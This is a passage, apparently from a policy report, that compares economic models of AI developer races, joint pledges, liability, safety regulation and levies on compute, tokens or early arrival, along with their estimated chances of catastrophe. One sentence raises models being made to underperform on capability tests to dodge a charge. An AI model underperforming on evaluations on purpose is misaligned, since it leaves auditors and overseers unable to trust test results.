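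| Situation | Developers accept another month if *V* is at least | With three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule for everyone | *r* | 0.25% a month |
| Each chooses alone, lottery for the prize | *Nr* | 0.75% a month |
| Race for the prize | *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 8.3% a month |

A developer that arrives a month earlier gains $5 billion, all of it from its rivals. A common rule removes that gain, so the rule's hurdle is 33 times lower.

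### How much faster do racing developers go?

In each situation, the developers slow down until *V* has fallen to the hurdle. Gan calculates where that happens.

| Situation | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
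| Three developers, common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, lottery for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The numbers for three racing developers are scenario inputs, not findings. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies "for the sake of example". Gan then set *κ* so that racing developers choose a 50% research share. The model shows how much difference a common rule would make if those inputs were right.

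Even at a research share of 0.06%, a developer ends up with more compute for research than its entire starting stock, because compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. The result therefore depends on compute continuing to double every six months for nearly six years.

The answer also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. When the chance at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to make developers choose a research share above 50%, even without a prize.

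Two forces raise the chance of catastrophe: developers race to be first, and each ignores some of the hazard from its own research. The share of the problem due to the race depends on which force is removed first. Removing the race first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement under a common rule. If each developer first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the race then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%.

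The order matters because the contest and the shared hazard magnify each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share is 44%, so the shared hazard matters slightly more.

The hurdle rises most when the second and third developers join. With the same business value and prize, it is 0.25% for one developer, 5.0% for two, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, adding rivals doesn't always make each one go faster, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

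### When one developer holds back alone

A promise by a single developer achieves much less than a common rule. In the next table, one of three developers cuts its research share, and the other two then choose their best response.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share of its rivals | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopted that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
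| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Each of these promises achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Keeping them also puts the developer at a disadvantage. By Gan's formulas, the developer that cuts its share to 0.06% has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize. Even after allowing for its better chance of surviving, its expected stake falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles.

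The rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe. But a closer race can also make them speed up, since a month's lead changes a developer's chance of winning most when that chance is near 50%.

When one developer slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each developer's other business, where *N* is the number of developers. That multiple is zero with two developers, so the rival always slows a little. It is three with three developers and eight with four. Gan's three developers are exactly at the threshold, so the rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. With four developers and the same prize, they would speed up.

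The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is probably a small step of this kind. If one of Gan's three developers arrived six weeks later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and examine their models. Gan's calculation holds safety effort fixed, so it leaves out any benefit from greater care. It also leaves out any example the delay sets for competitors.

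### Audits without a speed limit

The six companies that signed the White House accord accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan finds that the accord doesn't slow the race, because the hurdle stays at 8.3%. Turning the accord into law would make its audits compulsory but wouldn't change that hurdle.

The audits could still reduce risk. If they led every developer to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Developers would also race faster, raising research from 50% to 75% of compute, the most that the larger safety share allows. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

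Something similar happens if audits make safety research a quarter more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they speed up and it ends at 66%. Gan doesn't model audits leading a company to cancel a dangerous training run, which could be the most valuable effect of audits.

### Pledges between developers that can respond

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep it. A joint pledge on speed fails there because *V* is only 0.25% at the pledged pace, far below the 8.3% needed to stop a developer from speeding up. Real developers can change course when they see a rival break the pledge.

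Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises a company's own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that the threshold rises at half the racing speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both hold back to stay level with the threshold, their profits grow by 10%. When the risk above the threshold is constant and below 10% a year, both would rather race together than hold back together, so restraint can't last. When the risk is above 20%, holding back is worth it even against a rival that races, because it lowers a company's growth by only 20 percentage points.

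Between 10% and 20%, racing and holding back are both equilibria. A pledge can then work without a penalty, as in Banerjee and Wang's model of companies that keep their teams. Each company holds back because it expects that if it races, the other will race from then on.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide a new model can build up a lead before its rival reacts. If the companies in the example discount future profits at 30% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint can survive at most about three years of secrecy when the risk is 15% a year, one year when it is 12%, and six months when it is 11%. They suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track a developer's internal models and report on them before release.

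Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion because the companies in their model can use that information to respond when a rival breaks a commitment. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can use it only to decide how much risk to take.

Even so, faster information doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that advance until each decides to stop for good. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may keep going until a disaster is certain. The companies may also distrust each other, because some rivals might never stop. The race always ends in disaster when trust is low, but rarely when it is high.

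At intermediate levels of trust, companies may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then backfire, because a company that will soon know whether its rival has stopped would rather wait and stop second. Stopping first becomes attractive again only if detection gets even faster.

As in Han and colleagues' race model, the companies count only their own losses from a disaster, so they start holding back at a higher level of risk than society would want.

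### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them published their capability research immediately. They would then share one frontier, so no developer could get ahead or improve its odds of being first by hurrying. Each developer's research would bring everyone's arrival forward a third as much as under a common rule, and would raise the shared hazard a third as much. With both sides of the comparison divided by three, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.25%.

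A developer would still gain by keeping a discovery to itself, so it needs a reason to publish. Delaying publication gives the developer a head start until it publishes, which brings back part of the contest. Publication also gives the findings to foreign developers, an effect Gan's calculation leaves out. For that reason, the AI Futures Project would limit compulsory domestic publication mainly to safety research.

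### A levy on arriving early

A levy could also bring racing developers to the pace of the common rule by removing each developer's gain from arriving early. The derivation below follows from the formulas in Gan's paper but does not appear there.

Let *t* be a levy on each month by which a developer arrives earlier, as a fraction of its expected stake. One month gains the developer *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* before the levy, and costs it *V*/*N* in added hazard. At the pace of the common rule, *V* equals *r*. The developer has no reason to go slightly faster if *r*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* − *t*, which gives

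*t* = [(*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*]/*N*.

With three developers, *t* is (0.5% + 7.5%)/3, or about 2.7% of the stake for each month, which is $5.3 billion on a stake of $200 billion. The 0.5% term comes from *r* and has the same form as the levy in the automation model. The 7.5% term, 94% of the total, cancels what a developer gains at its rivals' expense.

A single developer would need no levy to reach this pace. With the same business value and prize, the required rate is 2.4% for two developers, 2.7% for three and 2.6% for four. Once a developer has a rival, the government wouldn't need to adjust the rate much as companies enter or leave.

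The levy could apply only to the months by which a developer arrives before the date the common rule would produce. Developers that kept to that date would pay nothing, so they would have less reason to fight this levy than a levy on all their research. A developer that arrived after 18 months instead of 69 would pay 51 times 2.7% of the stake, or about 138% of it.

For society as a whole, the levy should be higher to reflect what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe, and lower to reflect what customers would gain from having better AI sooner.

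Sharing the prize would also slow the race. If three developers agreed to split half of the prize equally, *π* would fall from one half to one quarter. At that value, Gan finds a research share of 8.4% and a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75%. A regulator could check payments more easily than research, although competition authorities might object to rivals pooling their rewards. Taking a flat share of all profits would not slow the race, since it leaves *π* unchanged.

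### What could make the levy fail

Nobody can observe how many months early a developer is, because that depends on a hypothetical date. The government would have to charge for something it can measure, such as compute used for research, and Faivre and Cen list measurement among the main pitfalls of AI taxes.

Small errors would matter a great deal at the common rule's pace. If a developer secretly used 1% of its safety compute for capability research, its research share would rise from 0.06% to 0.11%, and by Gan's formula it would arrive about five months sooner. It would avoid a levy worth about 14% of its stake.

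The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capability research, because most projects involve some of both. It proposes making developers publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, so that rivals would benefit from any capability research disguised as safety work. If a charge were based on capability tests, developers would have a reason to make their models underperform on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

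Even with perfect measurement, the formula only removes the incentive to go slightly faster, and a developer could still gain by going much faster. In the three-developer example, suppose the levy is a fixed $5.3 billion a month and two developers keep to the common rule. If the third arrives 14 months before them, its chance of the prize rises from 33% to 59%. Its expected stake grows by about 40%, even after allowing for the added hazard, while the levy costs it only 37% of the original stake.

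A levy that takes 2.7% of the developer's current stake each month would remove this gain, because the charge would grow as the developer pulled ahead. But the government would have to value that stake, and a company's share price reflects much more than its chance of winning a race.

Gan also warns that if the takeoff period lasted nine months instead of 18, the value of a month would peak at a research share of 16% and fall beyond it. A developer at the point where the formula balances could then do better by either nearly stopping or racing at full speed, so a levy based on the formula might push developers in either direction.

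Foreign rivals set a tighter limit on how far one country can slow its developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the US halted AI development, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and using American discoveries. A levy that stretched the takeoff period to 69 months in the US alone would give a Chinese developer far more than the year it needs. The AI Futures Project still supports a US slowdown, partly because weak security lets China steal whatever American developers build and because the US could speed up again.

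Lifland (2026), writing for the same group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that some domestic rules even raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe. A cap on monthly risk slows the leading country most in the last and most dangerous months, when the follower can catch up. Rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid some of the added risk.

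An agreement between the two countries would address the problem, but it becomes harder to sustain over time. Compute keeps growing during a joint pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and fewer than six after two years. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, less than half of the 69 months that the takeoff period would last under the common rule.

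## Does more competition always make AI less safe?

Adding rivals weakens restraint in both Gan's race model and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of automation. Neither model lets companies choose how much to spend on safety. Results vary more in models that include that choice or let companies learn from each other's accidents. In some of these models, a levy or a weak safety rule makes AI systems less safe.

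### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each developer divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

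When a fixed pool of resources is split among more developers, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This is probably because a developer's safety work only matters if that developer finishes first, which is less likely when it has many rivals.

When there are more than a critical number of developers, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every developer 100, and otherwise earns the winner 100. Finishing first is then worth −20 on average, but letting a rival finish first is worth −60. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda making the same point, that companies may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit them even if they left the race.

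*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model and calls these conditions the "suicide region". It also finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe releases, even though no company could pay for the worst outcome. Smaller accidents and catastrophes come from the same failure to control the system, so a developer that fears paying for smaller accidents has a reason not to release an unsafe system.

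### Why a tax on resources can backfire

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every developer more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer on arrival if the number of developers is below the critical number, and more dangerous if it is above. A tax or limit on resources therefore delays AGI, but makes it more dangerous if there are fewer developers than that.

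A simplified calculation with invented numbers, which is not the paper's proof, shows how this can happen. It assumes that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one month. A developer gains from hurrying because it may finish first, and because finishing ends a race that a careless rival might otherwise win. The danger from rivals grows in proportion to their pace. The value of a developer's own safety work grows in proportion to its pace, because a faster developer is more likely to build AGI first.

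| | Few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of finishing first | 10 | −10 |
| Expected loss if the race continues | 20 | 40 |
| Total gain from hurrying | 30 | 30 |
| Total gain from hurrying at half the pace | 20 | 10 |
| Change in the gain from hurrying | −33% | −67% |
| Change in the value of safety work | −50% | −50% |

If a tax halves every developer's pace, the expected loss from a continuing race also halves, while the value of finishing first stays the same. With few developers, the gain from hurrying falls less than the value of safety work, so they move resources from safety to speed. With many developers, the gain from hurrying falls more than the value of safety work, so they do the opposite.

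The tax still delays AI development, and the extra time could outweigh the loss of safety. Gan's model includes the benefit of delay but not the loss of safety, because its developers can't respond to a tax by spending a smaller share on safety. A levy on computing power could have either effect, depending on how developers divide what they have left. A levy on speed alone wouldn't push developers away from safety, but regulators would again have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

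UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda's alternative is to limit the number of competitors and then support them so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. This would also give the remaining companies more market power. The model covers the risk from the race but not the prices buyers would pay afterwards.

### Restraint that spreads, and a rival that helps

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about a promise by a single developer. In their model, if one developer can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Their developers can also respond to a safer rival by becoming safer, whereas Gan's can respond to a slower rival only by changing their own pace.

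Adding a cautious competitor can even reduce the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed improves welfare in some circumstances, partly because private developers respond by taking more care. The effect of another developer therefore depends on its goals as well as on how many rivals it joins.

A developer's position in the race may matter too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that increased their own risk. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe kind. If companies react the same way, two developers with a wide gap between them could be more dangerous than several that are level. But the players were individuals in a simplified game, and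 they did not answer to boards, customers or regulators as companies do.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model when companies release a system that might be unsafe, using two companies and two periods. A company can release its system immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately in the first period and release it in the second. A company that releases an unsafe system pays for part of the harm and then withdraws the system. If the system is safe, the company keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives later, for example because early users supply data that improves the system or find it hard to switch.

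Suppose a safe system earns $100 million per period and an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million. The two companies' systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. Private tests always reveal the truth, so nobody learns anything from an early release. The table shows each company's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| Share kept by a company that releases first | Both wait | It releases alone | It waits while its rival releases | Both release | Equilibrium |
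|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5 | 26 | 9 | 17.5 | Both release early |
| 70% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | Both release or both wait |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17 | 18 | 17.5 | Both wait |

In all three cases, the companies would earn most if both waited. At 80%, each earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. At 70%, a company releases early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out.

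Companies are more likely to race when their systems are similar. A head start helps a company only if its rival's system is also safe, because otherwise there is no later competitor to keep out. If the two companies' systems were unrelated, both would be safe about 20% of the time instead of 45%. Both companies waiting would then be an equilibrium, even if the first company got an 80% share. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging varied approaches to AI. They also suggest supporting models that anyone can download, which reduce the first company's advantage.

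Competition can also slow releases. Suppose the chance that the systems are unsafe is 60%, tests catch only 70% of unsafe systems, and the first company to release keeps 60% of the market. If one company releases early, it earns $4 million on average, while its rival learns from the result and earns $16 million. If both wait, they rely on the tests and earn $4.7 million each. Neither wants to go first, so both wait, although a release by either company would raise their combined profit from $9.4 million to $20 million.

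This delay hurts the companies but not always society. Suppose customers gain another $100 million per period from a safe system. When the gains and losses to customers, companies and everyone harmed are added up, early release is better only if an unsafe system does less than about $272 million of harm. Choi and colleagues find that for large enough harms, society does best when neither company releases early, unless the second period matters much more than the first.

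When the first company keeps 80% of the market, both periods count equally and liability equals one period's profit, how competition distorts the companies' timing depends on how likely their systems are to be unsafe. If the chance is between 50% and about 62%, the companies may rush. Between 62% and 73%, they may wait too long for their own good, and above 73% they wait whether they compete or cooperate. These ranges exclude races driven only by fear of missing out, which can occur over a wider range of risks.

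The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one period. If the first accident were irreversible, a company couldn't use the news to limit the damage. The model also has only two companies, so it can't show whether a third would make companies rush more or give them another reason to wait.

### What liability can and can't fix

Choi and colleagues calculate the liability that makes a single company choose the release date that is best for society. It equals the harm multiplied by the company's share of the total benefit, which is its profit plus its customers' gains. If an unsafe system does $1 billion of harm, and customers gain as much from a safe one as the company does, the right liability is $500 million. Charging the full $1 billion would make the company too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only half of the benefit.

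With two companies, this liability makes their combined interest match society's, but each still wants to release first, so higher liability shifts the race to less risky systems without ending it. Under the $500 million liability, neither would rush out a system with a 55% chance of being unsafe. But if the first to release kept 80% of the market, both would rush out a system with an 18% chance, even though each would earn $41 million by waiting instead of $37 million.

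A levy could remove the remaining incentive to release early, though Choi and colleagues don't draw this inference. In the first example, with an 80% share for the first company and $100 million of liability, a company gains $3.5 million by releasing early if its rival waits and $8.5 million if its rival also releases early. A levy slightly above $8.5 million per early release would make both companies wait, so neither would pay it. With a 70% share, a joint pledge could make both companies wait without a penalty, because neither would gain by releasing alone.

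The government would have to decide what counts as early. If policy can't do much about the advantage of being first, Choi and colleagues favour direct regulation based on risk assessment, like the European Union's AI Act.

### When competition among buyers pays for safety

Most AI models reach the public through other companies' products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses business or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training helps all of its buyers, while an agency's training helps only that agency.

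Safety lets the provider charge higher fees, so its reward for safety grows with the number of buyers. A buyer with more rivals sells less, so it gains less from its own training. Buyers top up the provider's training when it falls short of the level they want, so the final level is the provider's level or the level buyers want, whichever is higher. The next table puts invented values into Tsoy's formulas and measures safety on an index.

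| Number of buyers | Level the buyers want | Level the provider would choose alone | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| 5 | 83 | 75 | 83 |
| 10 | 67 | 81 | 81 |
| 20 | 51 | 84 | 84 |

As the number of buyers grows, the final level of safety first falls and then rises. Making the buyers' products more similar is a separate change, and it lowers the provider's safety spending if the provider charges by the token. In the example with ten buyers, raising similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 on Tsoy's scale of 0 to 1 would cut the provider's training by about a quarter.

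Competition also leads buyers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer chatbot takes customers from rivals. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the same wish to win sales from rivals adds to excessive automation. Whether this competition for sales helps or harms outsiders depends on whether customers reward the safer product. The provider tends to spend too little on safety, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its safety work creates. The buyers would gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee and has no reason to pay for benefits to the others.

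These results apply to everyday errors, such as offensive replies or bad advice. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where customers can't compare products by their past accidents. The main model has only one provider, so the results also don't cover a race between developers.

### Fines, subsidies and a levy on tokens

In Tsoy's model, a fine for each accident raises safety spending because buyers lose more when the AI fails and will pay more for a safer one. A subsidy raises it by making training cheaper. If the provider does all the safety training, then with the values used in the table, either doubling the cost of each accident or subsidising half of the training bill would increase safety training by about 59% and cut accidents per use by about 21%.

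The fine and the subsidy differ in who pays. With the fine, the provider spends $15.9 million, and the buyers' accident costs rise by 59% even though accidents become rarer. With the subsidy, the provider and the government each spend about $7.9 million, and the buyers' accident costs fall. Fines raise money but lower profits, so they could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy avoids this but needs funding, and Tsoy suggests the government could raise part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

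A subsidy also has to reach the right company. If buyers still do some of the training themselves, extra help for them raises the final level of safety. If the provider does all of it, the subsidy should go to the provider.

Tsoy doesn't study a levy on tokens, but the formulas imply that one would reduce safety spending. Unlike a fine, the levy is the same whether or not the system causes accidents, and it shrinks the market that funds safety. Suppose a unit of the buyers' service costs 40 cents to supply, no customer would pay more than $1, and the levy adds 10 cents. The provider cuts its safety training by about 11%, and accidents per use rise by about 6%. But use falls by 17%, so total accidents fall by about 11%.

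A levy on tokens can therefore make each use less safe and still reduce total harm. A fine on accidents is better for safety per use, as long as someone can trace accidents to the companies responsible.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards never reduce total safety spending while the companies stay in the market, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that they can. In their basic model, one company (the generalist) builds a general-purpose AI system, and another (the specialist) then adapts it for a particular use. The two companies agree in advance how to share the revenue, which rises with the final product's safety.

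Suppose safety is measured on an invented scale, and the companies equally split total revenue of $100 million times the final safety level. Each company pays $100 million times the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.75m | $18.75m |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | $24.5m | $0.49m |
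| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | $25m | $25m |

Under the second rule, the generalist knows the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves the specialist to do all the work for almost no profit. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a minimum of 0.38 lowers final safety to 0.38. Minimums above 0.5 raise safety, at least until the companies can no longer cover their costs.

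Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the specialist backfires however the companies share the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the safety added. In their simulation with three specialists, a minimum safety standard that applies only to specialists lowers safety in two of the three fields. Tsoy attributes the different result to the model's simpler costs and its lack of competing buyers and detailed bargaining over fees. The danger of a weak rule backfiring is therefore clearest when two companies work closely together on one product and the generalist provides much of its safety.

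### Rules that companies would choose

The third row of the table doubles safety and leaves both companies better off than they would be with no rule, but they couldn't achieve this outcome with an ordinary promise. If the generalist kept its word and reached 0.5, the specialist could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5. The specialist would then earn $31.25 million instead of $25 million, while the generalist's profit would fall to $12.5 million. The generalist expects this, so it doesn't spend the extra money.

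A rule for both companies solves the problem by acting as a commitment device, which stops a company from going back on a promise it wants others to believe. Each company in the example would pay up to $6.25 million to have the rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers in a race make similar requests because a common rule reduces the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals.

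How strict the rule is and where it is placed both matter, since the companies would resist one so strict that it used up their profits. The companies gain here only because customers pay more for safety. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, the rule companies would choose for themselves can be much weaker than the best rule for society.

A levy on safety shortfalls could avoid the backfiring effect, although Laufer and colleagues don't consider one. If the specialist alone paid $20 million times the gap between the final safety level and 1, it would add 0.35 whatever the generalist did. The generalist would still add 0.25, so final safety would rise to 0.6. The generalist couldn't leave its share of the work to the specialist, because the specialist would no longer have a fixed target to reach. Charging both companies at a $50 million rate would lead them to a safety level of 1, where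 neither would owe the levy. But the government would need to measure safety reliably across its whole range, whereas a minimum standard requires only a pass-or-fail test.

### Assumptions and answers side by side

The table's columns on competition, harm and extra competitors describe the models and their results. The entries on levies are inferences, except for the levy that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive in the automation model and the fines and subsidies in Tsoy's model.

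| Model | Who competes, and for what | Where the harm falls | Effect of more competitors | A pledge | A levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Companies that use AI, for sales | Rivals' sales and workers' income | More automation than is best for the companies together | Fails without enforcement if companies choose only once | A charge per automated task corrects the excess, and the rate rises with the number of companies |
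| Gan | Developers, to be first | All developers, and society | Higher total risk in the cases calculated | One developer's promise achieves much less than a common rule | Has to cancel the gain from arriving early |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Developers with limited resources, to reach AGI first | Everyone, including companies outside the race | More speed and less safety, though a cautious public project can help | A credible promise by one developer slows its rivals | On all resources, it can make AGI more dangerous on arrival if there are few developers |
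| Choi and colleagues | Two developers, for the larger market share | Society, with the developer paying part | Two competitors may release too early or wait too long, compared with two that cooperate | Holds if neither gains by releasing alone | A charge on early release can stop a rush |
| Tsoy | Companies that buy one provider's model, for customers | Mainly the buyers, through lost business and fines | The provider spends more, while total safety first falls and then rises | Buyers would gain by jointly paying for safety, but none wants to pay for the others | Fines raise safety, while a token levy lowers safety per use but can reduce total accidents |
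| Laufer and colleagues | Nobody in the basic model, where a generalist and a specialist share revenue | Not modelled separately, since low safety simply reduces revenue | Not modelled | The specialist gains by breaking its promise | A charge on missing safety avoids the backfiring effect of a weak minimum |

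## Which levies would change what AI developers do?

A levy restrains a developer only if it raises the cost of the choice that does the harm. A tax on profit generally doesn't. Suppose a company earns a profit of *P*(*q*) by selling *q* units, and the government takes a share *τ* of it. The company keeps (1 − *τ*)*P*(*q*), so it sells units until one more adds nothing to that amount:

(1 − *τ*)*P*′(*q*) = 0, which holds exactly when *P*′(*q*) = 0.

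A tax that takes the same share of the profit from every unit doesn't change which quantity is most profitable. This is why neither the capital income tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model nor a promised share of profit changes what companies choose. The same applies to how much a developer spends on training and when it releases a model, as long as it decides by profit.

### When a profit tax does bite

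A profit tax leaves a developer's investment decisions unchanged only if the government shares in its costs and losses as fully as in its gains. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on a training run that has an even chance of bringing in $260 million or nothing, for an average gain of $30 million. If the government takes 40% of any profit and refunds 40% of any loss, the average gain is $18 million and the developer goes ahead. Without the refund, it keeps $96 million half the time and loses $100 million the other half, an average loss of $2 million, so it cancels the run. Letting companies deduct losses from later profits helps only those that survive long enough to earn them.

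OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali (2026) in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator.

The effect of a profit tax also depends on when a company can deduct its costs. Suppose a company uses its investors' money, which has to earn 6%, to buy $100 of chips that bring in $108 a year later and then wear out. It gains $2 before tax. If it can deduct the $100 at once, a 30% tax leaves it a gain of $1.40. If it can deduct the cost only when the money comes in, the tax takes $2.40 and the company loses 40 cents. If it borrows the money, deducts the cost at once and deducts the interest as well, the tax becomes a subsidy. Chips that brought in only $105 would lose $1 without the tax but make 56 cents with it.

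American companies can deduct the full cost of such equipment at once, under a rule called bonus depreciation. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to end it for data centres. In the example, ending it would slow construction more than a higher tax rate would.

Developers can also shift profits abroad to avoid tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, point out that multinational companies do this by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. If a developer transfers only ownership of these assets, it trains the same models and its home country loses tax revenue. If governments tax profits where the staff and machines are, the developer has a reason to move those too.

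### What a levy could fall on instead

A charge on an activity doesn't cancel out in this way, but each possible tax base tracks some harms and misses others. The table applies the standard theory of who bears a tax.

| Levy on | Harm it tracks | Harm it misses | Who pays if competition is weak | Who pays if competition is strong | How companies avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | Misuse and errors in everyday use, and job losses if business use counts | Risks from training and from unreleased models | Sellers and buyers | Buyers | Free or bundled tokens, and models that buyers run themselves |
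| Training compute | Risk from more capable models | Harm from how people use a finished model | The developer | Buyers, after some developers leave | Training abroad or more efficiently |
| Data-centre electricity | Grid costs and emissions | Anything that depends on what the computing is for | Sellers and buyers | Buyers | Moving the data centre |
| Revenue | Roughly, how much AI people buy | Free use and unreleased models | Sellers and buyers | Buyers | Selling AI as part of another product |
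| Windfall profit | None directly | All of them | Shareholders | Nobody, since there is no windfall | Moving profit abroad |
| Automated tasks | Lost wages and spending | Accidents and misuse | Employers and their customers | Employers' customers | Using contractors, or starting a new company that never hires |

A charge on training compute comes closest to targeting the risk from more capable models. Training is a one-off cost, so a $500 charge would not change a single seller's most profitable price, which stays at $60 a unit, and the seller would bear the charge itself. In a crowded market, where companies only just cover their costs, some would drop out until the price rose enough to cover the charge.

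The charge would also need constant revision. Its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient, as Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon point out in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach the same capability, the rate would have to double every year to keep the charge for that capability the same. If developers respond by cutting safety work, as they can in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the systems they build later may be more dangerous.

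Electricity use is much easier to measure, but the tax rates under discussion are small next to the other costs of AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* values a leading Nvidia chip at $30,000, or about 86 cents an hour over four years of constant use. If the chip and its cooling draw a kilowatt, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would add just over 1% to that cost. The paper also cites a proposal for 5.2 cents, which would add 6%, but objects that a flat rate penalises data centres that run on clean power.

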